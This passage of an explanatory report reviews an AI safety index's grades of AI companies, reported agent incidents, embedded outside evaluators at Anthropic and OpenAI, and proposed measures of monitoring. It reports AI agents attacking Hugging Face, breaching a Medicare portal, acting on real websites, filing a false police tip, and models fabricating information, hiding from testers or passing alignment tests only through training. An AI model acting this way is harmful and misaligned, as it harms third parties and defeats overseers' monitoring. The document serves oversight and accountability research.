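| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

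Small differences between these letter grades mean little. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed one by 0.02 points. If five experts graded an area, two of them grading OpenAI one step higher would have been enough to close that gap. The difference between OpenAI and xAI is far too large to be explained by such small changes in grading.

### What happened at the top-graded companies

The same month the Index came out, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that about 700 agents had taken part. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent had also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government did not learn of it until September. By mid-October, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May and June. *OpenAI reveals more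 instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reports that some of the company's September disclosures concerned models that fabricated information or hid from testers. OpenAI also said that the industry could not responsibly continue at full speed for much longer.

Anthropic also reported incidents. On 9 October, it said its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. Anthropic called the effects minimal. In July, one of its models had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police, who marked it as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report this, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

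So the companies with the two highest grades both lost control of agents within months. One might conclude that their risk functions don't work, or that the grades are worthless. Both conclusions are too quick, because the number of known incidents depends on how many agents a company runs and how closely it watches them, as well as on how often they misbehave. An invented company shows how this can mislead:

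| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 1 million | 4 million |
| Serious incidents per million tasks | 20 | 10 |
| Actual incidents | 20 | 40 |
| Share that the company detects | 25% | 75% |
| Reported incidents | 5 | 30 |

Reported incidents rise sixfold even though each task is half as risky as before. Part of the increase is real, since the public suffers twice as many incidents. But someone who saw only the last row would think that the company's risk controls had failed, and a company that feared this reaction could report fewer incidents by monitoring less.

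Incident counts also become harder to interpret as models become more capable. A weak agent may try to break into another company's computers and fail, leaving no victim and no report, where a stronger agent with the same tendencies would succeed. A rise in incidents could then mean that capabilities have outgrown the controls, even if the controls are as good as they were the year before.

The 2026 disclosures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because the companies did not include the number of tasks or the share of incidents they thought they had caught. The long delays do suggest that detection or reporting was poor in at least two cases. The severity of the incidents is also harder to explain away than their frequency, because better monitoring may reveal an attack by hundreds of agents but doesn't cause it.

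### Is the Index a useful measure?

The Index has one clear success. One of the institute's recommendations to OpenAI was to evaluate the risks of internal use before deploying a model broadly inside the company. The experts graded only evidence from before 3 June, and the Hugging Face attack, which came from OpenAI's own testing, happened later. Every company also got very low grades for existential safety, which includes how well companies monitor and control models internally. A reader who looked at the D+ in this area instead of the overall C would have been less surprised by the summer's events.

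Every company faces the same questions, most of which carry over from one edition to the next, so readers can see when a company does worse. xAI has dropped from fourth place to seventh since the previous edition, and the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. The experts also asked that OpenAI's leaders lose their power to override the Safety Advisory Group, a change that a company would be unlikely to propose for itself.

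But the Index measures harm only indirectly. One of its 37 indicators, added in 2026, covers serious incidents involving a company's products, while ten cover information sharing. The institute concedes that it can't verify what companies tell it, and that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor safety. It got no usable survey answer from most companies about the size of their safety teams, so readers can't use the grades to tell whether more staff lead to better results.

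Some indicators also reflect the institute's own views. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could reject that statement and still test its models thoroughly. The Index is useful for identifying companies that publish almost nothing about safety, but much less useful for predicting which leading company will have the next accident.

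### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator who receives only the finished model comes too late for accidents like the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, adds in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend on a company's procedures and monitoring, which an evaluator can't examine by questioning a model.

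In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access like that of employees. Anthropic started in October with six METR employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The published terms differ a lot.

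| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, since October | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like", with company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and records. OpenAI decides on requests for more |
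| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, with nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information |

All three may tell readers when redactions have affected their conclusions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, also gives its full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This term is valuable because the committee can halt a release and otherwise depends on executives for most of its information. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the work, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

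METR will also work at OpenAI, where it plans to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but considers the programme a retreat from Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

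Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from office gossip, but it could also keep out the most useful thing an employee could tell an evaluator, that a manager ignored a warning. OpenAI has little reason to confirm that, and there may be no written record of it. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal. Employees may not speak freely anyway after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps whistleblowers at AI companies, sees those dismissals as a sign of how dangerous self-policing is.

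### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has shown that close outside review can find faults in a company's risk assessment. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests.

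With deeper access, METR disagreed with Anthropic on a more important point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August Risk Report, again accepted that catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version said the true figure might plausibly be higher than two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it made a very close call sound much more comfortable than it was, and outsiders would probably not have known this without METR.

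Outsiders still can't check METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable justification, since details of how to speed up AI research could intensify the race between developers.

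Because some material is redacted, readers must trust METR's judgement on a subject where experts disagree about methods. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. A model may do well on alignment tests only because its training taught it to pass them. An accountant can report that a company's books follow the rules without publishing every invoice, because other accountants know the rules and would mostly reach the same verdict. AI evaluators have no such rules yet, so readers have much less reason to trust a verdict without evidence. Showing the redacted material to a second group of experts, who would publish only whether they agreed, would reduce the problem without helping competitors.

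*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, some of its staff have close social ties to staff at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR discloses the social ties and says it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, but its willingness to contradict Anthropic in public suggests that these ties have not silenced it. The complaint about staffing should be the easiest to fix, because METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The complaint about authority is the most serious, because Anthropic could end the arrangement after a report it disliked.

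Security is also a legitimate reason for companies to limit outside evaluators' access. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with access to several companies' unreleased models would be a very attractive target and would need to spend a substantial part of its budget on security.

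### Measures that would answer the question

Apollo warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight in decisions. Evaluators with access to internal records could help by collecting a few simple measures of how the risk function performs. A company could manipulate some of these measures, so they are more useful together.

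| Measure | What it would help to show | How a company could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planned tests that staff finish before launch | Whether testers have enough people, compute and time | By planning fewer tests |
| Launches delayed or changed after an objection | Whether the risk function has influence | By counting delays that happened for other reasons |
| Overrides, and what happened after each | Whether executives were right to ignore the warning | By recording an override as a compromise |
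| Time from incident to detection, and from warning to fix | Whether monitoring works and anyone acts on it | By closing cases after a superficial repair |
| Share of planted faults that monitors catch | How many real incidents the company probably misses | By planting easy faults |
| Serious incidents per million agent tasks | Whether control is improving as use grows | By narrowing the definition of "serious" |

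Planted faults are particularly valuable because they help outsiders interpret the number of reported incidents. If monitors at the invented company above caught 75% of planted faults and the company reported 30 incidents, the estimated real number would be 40. It could be higher, because real misbehaviour may be harder to spot than a planted fault. METR has done a similar exercise at OpenAI, stress-testing the company's monitors, and the two have a preliminary agreement to do another.

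Launches that executives approve over the risk function's objections would show whether its warnings are any good. Suppose executives override ten objections in a year and four of those launches lead to a serious incident, compared with three of the 90 launches that drew no objection. That is 40% against about 3%, so the executives should have listened more often. If the two rates were the same, the objections would have been little use as warnings, and more staff of the same kind might not help. One year at one company would provide too few cases to be sure, but the record would become more informative every year.

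Outsiders could not tell from any of these measures alone whether more resources prevent harm. Companies would also have to record how many testers and how much compute each model received, and then compare models. Even this comparison could mislead, because a sensible company tests its most dangerous models the most. Those models could then have the most incidents, and testing would appear to cause them.

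A legal minimum would avoid part of this problem. If California passes SB 27 and sets a minimum share of compute for risk mitigation, some companies will have to increase their spending whether or not their models have become more dangerous. Researchers could compare how quickly those companies detected and fixed faults before and after the change, using companies that already met the minimum as a control group. Each group would include only a handful of companies, but each company would have thousands of small faults to count.
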